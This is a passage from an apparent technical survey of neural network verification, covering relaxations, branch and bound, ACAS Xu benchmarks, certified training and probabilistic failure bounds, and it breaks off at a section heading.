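Exact analysis can also describe every counterexample. With t = 1.98, it returns the whole thin strip of counterexamples along the right-hand edge of the square, whereas an attack returns single points in that strip. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called NNV that can do this. In the competition, NNV first ran the network on sampled inputs to look for a counterexample. If it found none, it tried increasingly precise over-approximations and then, where possible, exact star sets.

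How much precision a method loses depends on the region. Zonotopes and star sets lose no precision in the linear steps or at a ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the region, while intervals can lose precision even in the linear steps. Both neurons are always active in the region of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.25), so a zonotope is exact there.

| Method | Range of y, whole square | Range of y, radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.25) |
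|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Zonotopes | −1 to 3 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Exact star sets | 0 to 2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

Local robustness over a small radius is easier to prove for the same reason. Fewer neurons can switch, so there is less to split or approximate.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The networks in the Reluplex experiments came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the system's advice in a table of over 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 networks totalling less than 3 MB. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs score the possible advisories (clear of conflict, or a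 weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault between the simulated points.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Property 1 concerns a distant and much slower intruder, and requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours and timed out on the other four. Properties 3 and 4 require that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved each for 42 networks, taking a total of 7.8 hours for Property 3 and 3.5 hours for Property 4.

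Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network, so their times are easy to compare with those of a newer tool. The table lists them beside the results that Kaulen and colleagues recorded in 2025 for nnenum, a verifier based on star sets.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Time | nnenum, 2025 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | holds | 5.4 hours | holds | 1.9 seconds |
| 6 | holds | 50.1 hours | holds | 4.7 seconds |
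| 7 | timed out | – | violated | 32.7 seconds |
| 8 | violated | 11.1 hours | violated | 1.2 seconds |
| 9 | holds | 27.7 hours | holds | 2.9 seconds |
| 10 | holds | 5.5 hours | holds | 1.5 seconds |

Where both tools reached a verdict, nnenum was between 10,000 and 40,000 times faster. It ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors, but hardware can explain only a small part of the speedup. nnenum starts with over-approximations that are quick to compute and refines them only where they fail, so it runs the slower exact analysis less often. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, three tools decided all 186 of the benchmark's combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination.

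Even in 2017 the solver examined only a tiny fraction of the 2^300 possible patterns. Its proof of property 6 took 548,496 splits, nested at most 50 levels deep.

Proof time depended on the size of the region as well as on the network. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five points in one network. At one point, proving robustness within radius 0.01 took 6 seconds, while proving it within radius 0.1 took about four hours. At another, Reluplex found a counterexample within radius 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025, so the largest safe radius lies between 0.025 and 0.05.

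### What each verdict means

Verifiers search for counterexamples, so many print "unsat" when a property holds and "sat" when it does not. The third verdict is "unknown", which includes timeouts.

A verdict of "holds" means that every input in the stated region meets the output condition. It applies only to the network and weights that were checked, so it is no longer valid after retraining. It also covers only the specified property. The proofs of properties 3 and 4 establish that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead, but not that an aircraft following their advice will avoid a collision, a question Katz and colleagues left to future work. A user also has to trust the verifier, including its arithmetic. Some solvers, including the version of Marabou studied in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), reduce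 that dependence by producing a proof that a separate program can check.

"Violated" means that at least one input in the region breaks the condition. The evidence is the input itself, which anyone can run through the network. An over-approximation that reaches into the forbidden range does not prove a violation. In the running example, intervals allow y to reach 4, but no input gives more than 2. The verdict also doesn't measure how common such inputs are or how much they matter. Property 2 says that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found it violated in 35 of the 36 networks it checked. The researchers later judged these violations acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so the fault lay in the specification. The counterexample to property 8, by contrast, confirmed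 a disagreement between the network and the original table that simulations had already revealed, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

An "unknown" result supports no conclusion about the network. The property may hold, as it does when intervals fail to prove the requirement with t = 3. It may also be false, as with Property 7, which requires that a network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. In 2017, verification of Property 7 timed out without finding a proof or a counterexample, even though the property was false.

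## How does optimisation bound the worst case?

A verifier that runs out of time returns "unknown", even if it was close to a proof. Optimisation calculates how close the worst input in the region comes to breaking the requirement, rather than only whether any input breaks it. Even an unfinished calculation is useful, because it puts bounds on that value.

### A margin with a bound on each side

The margin of an input is the amount by which the network's output meets the requirement. In the running example it is t − y. For a classifier it is usually the true label's output minus the largest of the others. If m(x) is the margin at x, the task is to find

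m* = min m(x) over all x in the region

The requirement holds exactly when m* is at least 0. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Global optimization of objective functions represented by ReLU networks*, contrast optimisation problems like this one with the "yes or no" questions that verifiers answer. Such a verifier can find m* only by trying one value of t after another.

Any input gives an upper bound on m*, because the minimum cannot exceed the margin of any one input. A gradient attack can quickly find an input with a low margin. A relaxation gives a lower bound, because it allows everything the network can do and more. If the lower bound is at least 0, the requirement holds. If the upper bound is negative, the attack has found a counterexample. Otherwise the question remains open, and the gap between the bounds measures the remaining uncertainty about m*.

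In the running example it is simpler to bound y itself, so an attack now gives the lower bound and a relaxation gives the upper bound. An attack reaches y = 2 and interval propagation shows that y is at most 4, so the maximum lies between 2 and 4. The requirement therefore fails for any t below 2 and holds for any t from 4 upwards. Better relaxations shrink the range in between.

### An exact formulation

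A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Huang shows in his lecture how to write a layer of ReLUs in this form. Each neuron, with sum s and output h, gets a variable b that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- h ≥ s
- h ≥ 0
- h ≤ s + Mb
- h ≤ M(1 − b)

M is a constant at least as large as the largest absolute value s can take. If b is 0, the inequalities force h to equal s and s to be at least 0, so the neuron is active. If b is 1, they force h to be 0 and s to be at most 0, so the neuron is inactive.

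Solving this program gives m* exactly, but the solver may have to try many combinations of zeros and ones. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) timed a mixed-integer solver on ten images of handwritten digits, with each pixel free to change by up to 0.1. The solver averaged 161 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 photographs, many runs hit a limit of 2,500 seconds.

If b may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is fast to solve but gives only a bound. Adding the last two inequalities gives 2h ≤ s + M, so h is at most s/2 + M/2. The smallest valid M in the running example is 2, which limits h to s/2 + 1. Setting M to 100 would not change the exact answer, but the relaxed program would then allow h to reach s/2 + 50.

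### The triangle relaxation

Most relaxations use separate bounds for each neuron instead of a single M. Suppose that s lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The triangle relaxation, in the form given by Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, replaces h = ReLU(s) with three inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
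- h ≥ s
- h ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of h against s, the relaxation's constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU follows the two lower sides. If s cannot change sign, the neuron is linear over the whole region and needs no relaxation.

Both sums in the running example run from −2 to 2, so the upper side of each triangle is h ≤ s/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives

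y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2

Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3, the same upper bound that zonotopes gave. The triangles lose precision at the input (1, 0), where both sums are 1. Both neurons output 1 there, but each triangle allows an output of 1.5.

The values of l and u come from applying the same method to the earlier layers, one neuron at a time. Salman and colleagues point out that a practical network can have millions of neurons and so millions of these subproblems. A general linear programming solver is too slow to solve that many.

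### Carrying linear bounds through the layers

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids the solver by keeping just one straight line above each ReLU and one below it. To find an upper bound on the output, it works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons.
2. Replace each neuron with its upper line if its weight is positive, and with its lower line if its weight is negative.
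3. The result is a linear function of the layer before. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Find the largest value of this linear function over the region, which for a box follows directly from the coefficients.

In the running example these steps give y ≤ x1 + 2 again. They consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly.

The triangle has two lower sides, but CROWN uses a single lower line. Any line h ≥ αs with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the best slope depends on which bound the verifier is computing. In the running example, setting α = 1/2 for both neurons gives y ≥ x1, and x1 can be as low as −1. The zonotope gives the same lower bound because its lower line must be parallel to its upper one. Setting α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is the exact lower bound.

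A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. Since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, the verifier can stop at any time. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the results as competitive with those of linear programming.

These bounds are fast but can be very loose. Li and colleagues compared them with the exact minimum margin on ten images of digits. When pixels could change by up to 0.01, CROWN's bound was off by 0.472 on average and α-CROWN's by 0.467. When pixels could change by up to 0.1, the average errors rose to 42.7 and 35.5. For these larger changes, CROWN took about 2 milliseconds per image and α-CROWN about 110.

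### Branch and bound

To tighten a loose bound, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds each part separately. Like Reluplex, it splits on a neuron that could be active or inactive. It then drops every part whose bound already meets the requirement and splits the others again. The bound for the whole region is the worst of the bounds for its parts.

The table follows this procedure on the running example with t = 2.

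| Part of the problem | Upper bound as a formula | Largest value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x1 + 2 | 3 | split on h1 |
| h1 off | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | done |
| h1 on | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 | 3 | split on h2 |
| h1 and h2 on | 2x1 | 2 | done |
| h1 on, h2 off | x1 + x2 | 2 | done |

The search ends with three parts, called leaves, and proves that y is at most 2. An attack has already reached 2, so 2 is the exact maximum. Checking every activation pattern would have taken four calculations, but the leaf with h1 off covers two patterns. In a large network, one leaf can cover an enormous number of patterns.

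Splitting on h1 did not improve the overall bound by itself, because the part with h1 on still allowed a value of 3. Some splits improve the bound only after further splits.

A split also adds information that basic bound propagation cannot use. If both neurons are on, y equals 2x1, and its lowest value over the square is −2. But both neurons are on only if x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are at least 0, and then y cannot be negative. β-CROWN adds this information through multipliers. For any β1 and β2 that are at least 0,

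2x1 ≥ 2x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2)

because the right-hand side subtracts only quantities that are at least 0. With both multipliers set to 1, the right-hand side is 0, which is the correct lower bound. The verifier adjusts the multipliers by gradient descent together with the slopes, hence the name of the full tool, α,β-CROWN. Akinwande and colleagues extend this approach from a network on its own to a network that controls a moving system, where the verifier can also split on the system's state.

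### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Better slopes and faster solvers can tighten a bound only up to a limit. The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of a ReLU, so no convex relaxation based only on each neuron's own sum and output can be tighter. Salman and colleagues proved that this limit applies to a large family of verifiers, including those that solve the dual problem, an equivalent formulation in terms of multipliers.

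They then spent more than 22 years of processor time computing the best bounds possible within the limit. They measured the largest radius within which they could prove no adversarial example exists. The best relaxation improved this radius only slightly over an existing fast method. The smallest radius at which the PGD attack succeeded was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the proven radius. The gap between the two radii was therefore not mainly due to poor solvers.

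In the running example the limit is 3. It can be passed by a constraint that involves both neurons:

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1

This inequality holds in all four quarters of the square, and it brings the bound down to exactly 2 without any splits. Constraints like this are called multi-neuron cuts. Finding them takes a lot of computation, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) generates them for only two or three selected neurons. With these cuts, Marabou solved 301 of 344 robustness problems within 235 minutes each, compared with 202 without them. With cuts for nearly all neurons, it solved only 94, because the extra computation used up the time.

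A relaxation that treats neurons separately can also pass the limit if it uses each neuron's individual inputs as well as their sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops this approach. In the running example, x1 never exceeds 1, so h1 is at most 1 + x2 and h2 is at most 1 − x2. These bounds add up to exactly 2, so h1 + h2 cannot exceed 2.

Semidefinite relaxations describe the ReLU by h ≥ 0, h ≥ s and h(h − s) = 0. They replace every product of two variables with a new variable and require the matrix of these new variables to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products is. This requirement links neurons to one another. For the running example, the relaxation gives a bound of 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The matrix grows with the square of the number of neurons, so the method takes a lot of computation. Salman and colleagues add that it is unclear how to extend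 the method to other operations, such as max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values.

### Choosing splits and stopping early

Branching also gets past the limit, because a neuron that is fixed as on or off needs no triangle. The amount of computation depends heavily on which neurons the verifier splits. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, used in Marabou, that simulates splitting each of ten candidate neurons before choosing one, and counts how many other neurons each split fixes. If a split fixes *a* neurons in one case and *b* in the other, its score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Fixing five in each case scores 2.3, while fixing nine in one case and one in the other scores 0.8, so the method favours balanced splits.

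Lookahead takes time, so the verifier uses it only near the top of the search, where a bad choice slows it most. Lookahead raised the solving time for one easy problem from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, but cut it for a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds. On one benchmark, Marabou solved 47 of 235 problems with lookahead, up from 30, but on several digit-recognition networks the number solved barely changed. With lookahead, α,β-CROWN solved two more problems, and its average times on problems that needed branch and bound fell by 15% to 24%.

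*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* introduces BMiner, a tool that instead reduces the number of bound calculations. Bounds usually improve steadily as splits accumulate, so BMiner uses the rate of improvement to estimate how many splits a part will need, then makes them all at once. If it overshoots, it goes back. Its average time was 17% to 29% lower than α,β-CROWN's, but in the worst case it was 16.7% slower.

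A verifier can also save time by accepting a small gap between its bounds. Li and colleagues' verifier, also called E-Globe, stops when the upper and lower bounds on m* are within a chosen distance ε. This gives a precise estimate of m*, but doesn't settle whether the property holds if zero lies between the bounds. With ε = 1, the verifier could stop on the running example before any split, with the maximum bounded between 2 and 3. That would settle t = 3.5 but not t = 2.5.

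E-Globe takes its lower bounds from β-CROWN and has its own method for upper bounds. It writes each neuron's sum as p − q, where p and q are at least 0 and their product is 0, which makes p the neuron's exact output. A standard solver for non-linear problems then searches for a low margin, and every solution corresponds to a real input. On 100 CIFAR-10 images with a radius of 0.03, E-Globe's bounds were off by 0.003 on average. PGD was off by 0.204 where it returned a bound, but it took about 0.002 seconds, compared with up to 30 seconds for E-Globe.

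Li and colleagues report speedups of 100 to 1,000 times over mixed-integer solvers, depending on ε. For the complete method, which uses branching, the only evidence for this is a single hard problem that took the mixed-integer solver more than 2,000 seconds. The algorithm as printed also has an error. It updates the lower bound on m* for the whole region to the highest of the bounds for its parts, but a valid proof needs the lowest.

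### Bounds from the steepness of the network

It is possible to bound the worst case without looking at individual neurons, given a limit on how fast the output can change. A function w is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if

|w(x) − w(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) shows that most networks have such a constant, including recurrent networks, which process sequences. In the running example, K is 2 under the L∞ distance. The output at the centre of the square is 0 and no point in the square is more than 1 away from the centre, so evaluating the network once, at the centre, proves that y is at most 2 throughout the square.

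The difficulty is finding K. A simple method multiplies together each layer's largest amplification factor. Each layer in the running example can double a change, which gives K = 4 and a bound of 4, no better than the interval bound.

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, use K to guide a search for the global optimum. Take the line through the square where x2 = 0, and let K be 2.5, since their method needs a value above the true constant. Between two evaluated points a and b, the output cannot exceed

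(w(a) + w(b))/2 + K(b − a)/2

Plotted along the whole line, these limits form a sawtooth. The search repeatedly evaluates the network at the input below the highest peak, and each evaluation splits that tooth into two lower ones.

| Values of x1 evaluated | Highest output found | Highest tooth |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| also 0.4 | 2 | 2.15 |
| also −0.14 and 0.94 | 2 | 2.015 |

The search stops when the two numbers are within ε of each other, and Ruan and colleagues prove that it converges. With more inputs, they nest the searches, so each evaluation for x1 requires a search over x2, and so on. The amount of computation therefore depends mainly on how many inputs may vary, not on the number of neurons. If each search took ten evaluations, simple nesting would need 100 for two inputs and 100 million for eight.

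The DeepGO tool suits problems in which few inputs vary. On a network with two inputs and 250 neurons in six layers, it took 15 seconds. SHERLOCK, a tool based on mixed-integer programming, had taken nearly ten minutes on a different, more powerful machine. On digit images, DeepGO varied eight pixels at a time. For one image of a zero, it found that the network's confidence, initially 99.95%, could not fall below 74.36% however the chosen pixels changed, so the label could not change.

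The guarantee holds only if K is large enough. To speed up the search, Ruan and colleagues also estimate K by multiplying the steepest slope seen so far by a safety factor. This estimate becomes reliable as the number of evaluations grows without limit, but a real search stops after finitely many. If the search has missed a steep section, K may be too low and the reported bound may be false.

Bensalem, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging formal methods and machine learning with model checking and global optimisation* that global optimisation can connect the two fields. Formal methods rely on mathematical rigour, while machine learning gradually improves a model against data. Global optimisation also improves a solution step by step, but with a proof of convergence and often a bound on the remaining gap to the optimum. Bensalem and colleagues propose a specification language that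 covers robustness, fairness, data poisoning, privacy attacks and other properties, which they would check by global optimisation.

The argument is most convincing where the search has few dimensions. One example in Huang's lecture is GeoRobust, a tool that searches for the worst geometric transformation of an image. A rotation has one parameter, however many pixels the image has. When every pixel can change freely, a proof that the search eventually converges is little help if the search would take too long to be practical.

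### Training a network to have good bounds

Developers can also train a network so that its bounds are tight. Ordinary training reduces the loss on each example, while robust training reduces the maximum loss in the region around it, which is what PGD searches for. Adversarial training approximates this maximum with the loss at the point the attack finds, which may be below the maximum. Certified training instead uses an upper bound, often from interval propagation, which needs little enough computation to run at every training step.

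Training against a loose bound restricts the network more than the requirement does. Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 2. The running example already meets it, but its interval bound is 4. Training could halve both output weights to bring the interval bound down to 2, but the true maximum would then be only 1, half of what the requirement permits. In a classifier, this extra restriction reduces accuracy.

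Researchers have tried to reduce this drawback by having a network learn from a teacher network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses teachers that withstand attacks but have no certificate. It reports gains in line with the best recent improvements, but the method needs noticeably more computation during training or verification.

Certified accuracy, as defined in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), is the share of images for which a verifier proves robustness. Researchers often train with a bound that is quick to compute, then measure certified accuracy with a complete verifier. This can still take a lot of computation, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used machines with four high-end graphics processors each to do this for CIFAR-10. However, certified training makes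 verification easier. Salman and colleagues note that exact mixed-integer verification is fast on networks trained with a relaxed bound and much slower on normally trained ones.

The RobustBench results on CIFAR-10 give an idea of how much training for verifiability reduces ordinary accuracy. The small network trained this way has a certified accuracy of 32.24%, but its ordinary accuracy of 44.73% is 50 percentage points below that of the network with standard training. Some of this difference is probably due to the network's small size, and certified methods can do better. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, the leading certified results at RobustBench's radius come from Lipschitz-based methods.

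## How can the probability of failure be bounded?

A worst-case bound does not depend on how often each input in a region occurs. The running example reaches y = 2, so it violates the requirement for both t = 1.5 and t = 1.98. But if inputs are spread evenly over the square, y exceeds 1.5 about 14% of the time and 1.98 only about 0.5% of the time. Probabilistic verification bounds this failure probability, λ, under a given operational profile.

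### Failure probability and confidence

Suppose a tester draws 100 random inputs, finds no failure and reports with 95% confidence that at most 3% of inputs fail. The 3% is an upper bound on the failure rate over the inputs that the system will meet. Another draw of 100 inputs might have included a failure, so the 95% describes the tester's procedure, which gives a false bound at most 5% of the time over many repetitions.

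The same 100 passes also support a bound of 4.5% with 99% confidence, or 6.7% with 99.9%. The tester can get a lower bound by accepting less confidence, but only more tests can improve both. A method that draws no samples needs no confidence level, because its bound is certain, provided that the inputs follow the stated distribution.

### Adding up boxes

To obtain a certain bound, a verifier can divide the input space into boxes and add up their probabilities. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, do this with the split-and-bound procedure of ordinary verifiers:

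1. Start with the whole input space as one undecided box.
2. Take the undecided boxes with the highest probability and bound the network's output on each.
3. Mark a box safe if the bounds show that every input in it complies, and unsafe if they show that every input fails.
4. Split each remaining box in two and return to step 2.

At every stage, the failure probability is at least the total probability of the unsafe boxes and at most that of the unsafe and undecided boxes together.

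In the running example, suppose t is 1.5 and inputs are spread evenly over the square, which is divided into 64 boxes of side 0.25. A complete verifier finds that the eight boxes with x1 above 0.75 are entirely unsafe. Two more, in which x1 is between 0.5 and 0.75 and x2 is above 0.75 or below −0.75, contain both safe and unsafe inputs. The other 54 are entirely safe, so the failure probability is between 8/64 and 10/64. The true value is 9/64, because exactly half of each mixed box is unsafe.

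Looser bounds on the network's output widen the range, but it still contains the true probability of failure. The triangle relaxation cannot prove that two of the safe boxes are safe, which raises the upper bound to 12/64. Smaller boxes narrow the range. Cutting each of the two mixed boxes into quarters gives 8.5/64 to 9.5/64. If the system only receives inputs with x1 above 0, the boxes counted in the original bounds have twice the probability, so those bounds become 16/64 and 20/64.

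Boetius and colleagues applied their tool, PV, to Property 2 of the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks. The table gives bounds on the share of inputs that violate the property, and exact values that an earlier tool computed on different hardware. PV ran on a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

| Result | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
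| Bounds after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Bounds after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact value | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact value | 8.8 hours | 12.4 hours | 4.6 hours |

An ordinary verifier returns "violated" for all three networks, although network 5,8 violates the property about 15 times as often as network 4,9. An engineer who only needs to know whether the rate is below 5% can get an answer for each network within ten seconds.

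PV can also check statements that combine several probabilities. One is demographic parity, a fairness requirement that a disadvantaged group's chance of a favourable decision be at least a stated fraction, often 0.8, of an advantaged group's chance. Boetius and colleagues tested this on networks that predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. PV took less than 30 minutes with up to seven input variables but exceeded its one-hour limit with eight. With four variables, PV took hardly longer on networks with up to 10,000 neurons than on small ones. However, the larger networks were no more accurate on this task, so their decision boundaries may have been as simple as those of the small networks.

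### Why an exact count is hard

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) computes the exact share of inputs that violate a property. It uses an ordinary verifier to check whether each box of inputs contains any that violate the property and any that satisfy it. If a box contains both, the method splits it and checks each part. On a small two-input network, with inputs rounded to two decimal places, it counted 8,951 violating points out of 10,201, or 87.7%.

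The rounding guarantees that the splitting ends. In the running example, part of the boundary between safe and failing inputs is diagonal, so some box straddles it however small the boxes become. PV's bounds would approach the true failure probability, 9/64, without reaching it. They could show that the probability is at most 0.15, but not that it is at most 9/64. The proof that PV is complete excludes cases like this, where the threshold equals the true probability.

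Even with rounding, the count can take too long. Deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, and counting such inputs is at least as hard, since the count shows whether any exist. Marzari and colleagues proved that the counting problem is #P-complete, so it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are easy to check. They reuse the network that Katz and colleagues built from a 3-SAT formula. Each choice of true and false values that satisfies the formula matches exactly one violating input, so counting the violating inputs also counts the satisfying choices. For the formula "a or b or c", the count is seven, because only one of the eight choices makes all three false. No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

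### More inputs, more boxes

The number of inputs limits box methods more than the number of neurons does. If there are ten boxes along each axis and the boundary is a flat surface across the space, about 10 boxes lie on the boundary with two inputs, about 10,000 with five, and about 10^783 with the 784 pixels of a digit image.

One response is to place the cuts better. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, sample points near the boundary and fit a regression tree, which predicts a value through a series of threshold tests on the inputs. The thresholds become the edges of the boxes, and CROWN then checks each box. The samples affect only where the cuts are made, so the bounds remain certain. On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the method took 47 to 386 seconds and left a gap of 0.015 to 0.076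 between its bounds. Simply halving the longest side ran out of time after two hours, but this is a weak baseline, since Boetius and colleagues found that another splitting rule worked better in practice. On nine-input networks that control a rocket landing, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, and a gap of 0.65 leaves the failure probability almost unknown.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neurons instead of inputs. Fixing a neuron as active or inactive removes the need to relax it, however many inputs the network has. Each test problem is to decide whether the network meets its requirement with a probability of at least 95% when slight Gaussian noise is added to an input. For images, the requirement is that the true label scores higher than one randomly chosen wrong label. The table gives the share of problems solved within two minutes and the average time, for PV and for the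 better of two versions of BaB-prob.

| Network | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92%, 15 s | 48%, 64 s |
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 33%, 80 s | 100%, 0.25 s |
| Digits, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7%, 112 s | 57%, 65 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 0%, 120 s | 33%, 85 s |

Splitting on inputs is therefore better for networks with few inputs, and splitting on neurons is better for images. But splitting on a neuron's sign cuts the input space at a slant, and the probability of a slanted piece is hard to compute, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated each probability from 100,000 samples. Their results therefore hold only with a certain confidence, which they put above 99.99% for nearly all solved problems. The true confidence may be lower, because their calculation treats the final check as the only one, while the algorithm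 checks after every split and stops at the first sufficient result.

### What a run of passes proves

Sampling is often the only practical method for large networks, because the number of tests it needs does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs.

Suppose that n tests, drawn independently from the operational profile, all pass. If the failure probability were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester chooses a small number δ, such as 0.05, and rules out every p for which a clean run would be less likely than δ. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = δ, which gives the bound

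λ ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n), with confidence 1 − δ

For large n, the bound is close to ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and ln(20) is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n, which gives the 3% from 100 tests. In the running example with t = 1.98, the true failure probability is 0.5%, so the bound is correct but six times the true value.

If some tests fail, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, which rules out every p that would produce that many failures or fewer with probability below δ. With no failures in 1,000 tests the bound is 0.3%, and with three it is about 0.8%. A developer who repairs the network after a failure has to start again with new tests.

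### The one-in-a-billion problem

Aviation authorities commonly set a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument for conventional software and considered ways around it. The most appealing, redundancy, relies on programs failing independently. If three separately written programs each fail once in a thousand hours, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and Butler and Finelli argued that confirming independence to the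 required precision would take as much testing as confirming the original claim. Networks trained on similar data can also share mistakes, so the objection applies to them too.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. If the tester initially considers all failure rates equally plausible, then after T hours without failure the chance of surviving another s hours is T/(T + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To infer a much higher chance, the tester must start with strong grounds for confidence, which also need supporting evidence.

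Running a neural network is much faster than flying an aircraft. At a thousand inputs per second, three billion tests take 35 days. The harder part is drawing inputs from the operational profile and deciding whether each output is correct. A simulator can do both, but the resulting bound applies only to simulated inputs. If none of the 1.5 million simulated encounters behind the earlier ACAS Xu certification work had failed, they would support a bound of about two failures per million encounters like those simulated.

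### Reaching rare failures in stages

Multilevel splitting estimates a very small probability as a product of larger ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. It works as follows:

1. Draw a set of random inputs and compute how close each comes to failing.
2. Set a level that the most extreme inputs, say the top 10%, exceed, and discard the rest.
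3. Refill the set by taking random steps from the survivors, in a way that follows the original distribution but rejects any step below the level.
4. Repeat with higher levels until one reaches the failure threshold, then multiply the shares.

In the running example with t = 1.98, about 10% of inputs give a y above 1.63. About 10% of those exceed 1.96, and about half of those exceed 1.98. Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, the true failure probability. For a probability of one in a billion, nine levels of 10% would be enough. With 1,000 inputs per level, the method needs thousands of inputs and the random steps between them, instead of billions of independent tests.

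The saving depends on outputs rising as inputs get closer to a failure. If failures occupy a small region surrounded by low outputs, the method will probably discard every input near that region at the first level. The random steps can also stay close to where they started, leaving the refilled set less varied than it looks. The product is therefore an estimate, not an upper bound with a known confidence level like 1 − δ^(1/n). A tester can use it to compare networks or find rare failures, but it is weaker support for a claim that failures are rare.

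### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds the next output instead of the failure probability. If we draw 99 random inputs for the running example and sort their outputs, the 95th smallest will usually be near 1.81. The next random input's output is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 95% probability of not exceeding the 95th smallest. In general, with n calibration examples and an allowed error rate γ, the limit is the output ranked (n + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up, counting from the smallest. This guarantee holds for any network and input distribution, provided the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples.

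The 95% here combines the two probabilities distinguished at the start of this section, because it averages over both the next input and the choice of calibration set. The share of future inputs below the limit varies between sets of 99 with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so for one set it may be 92% or 98%. A tester who wants a separate confidence level can set the limit at a higher-ranked output. For example, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 5% of future inputs will produce an output above the largest of 59 random outputs. This is the same calculation as the zero-failure bound, because 0.95^59 is just below 0.05.

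The average also hides differences between inputs. A 95% guarantee over all road scenes can hold even when the error rate is much higher at night, if night scenes are rare in the calibration set.

### Certifying a vote under noise

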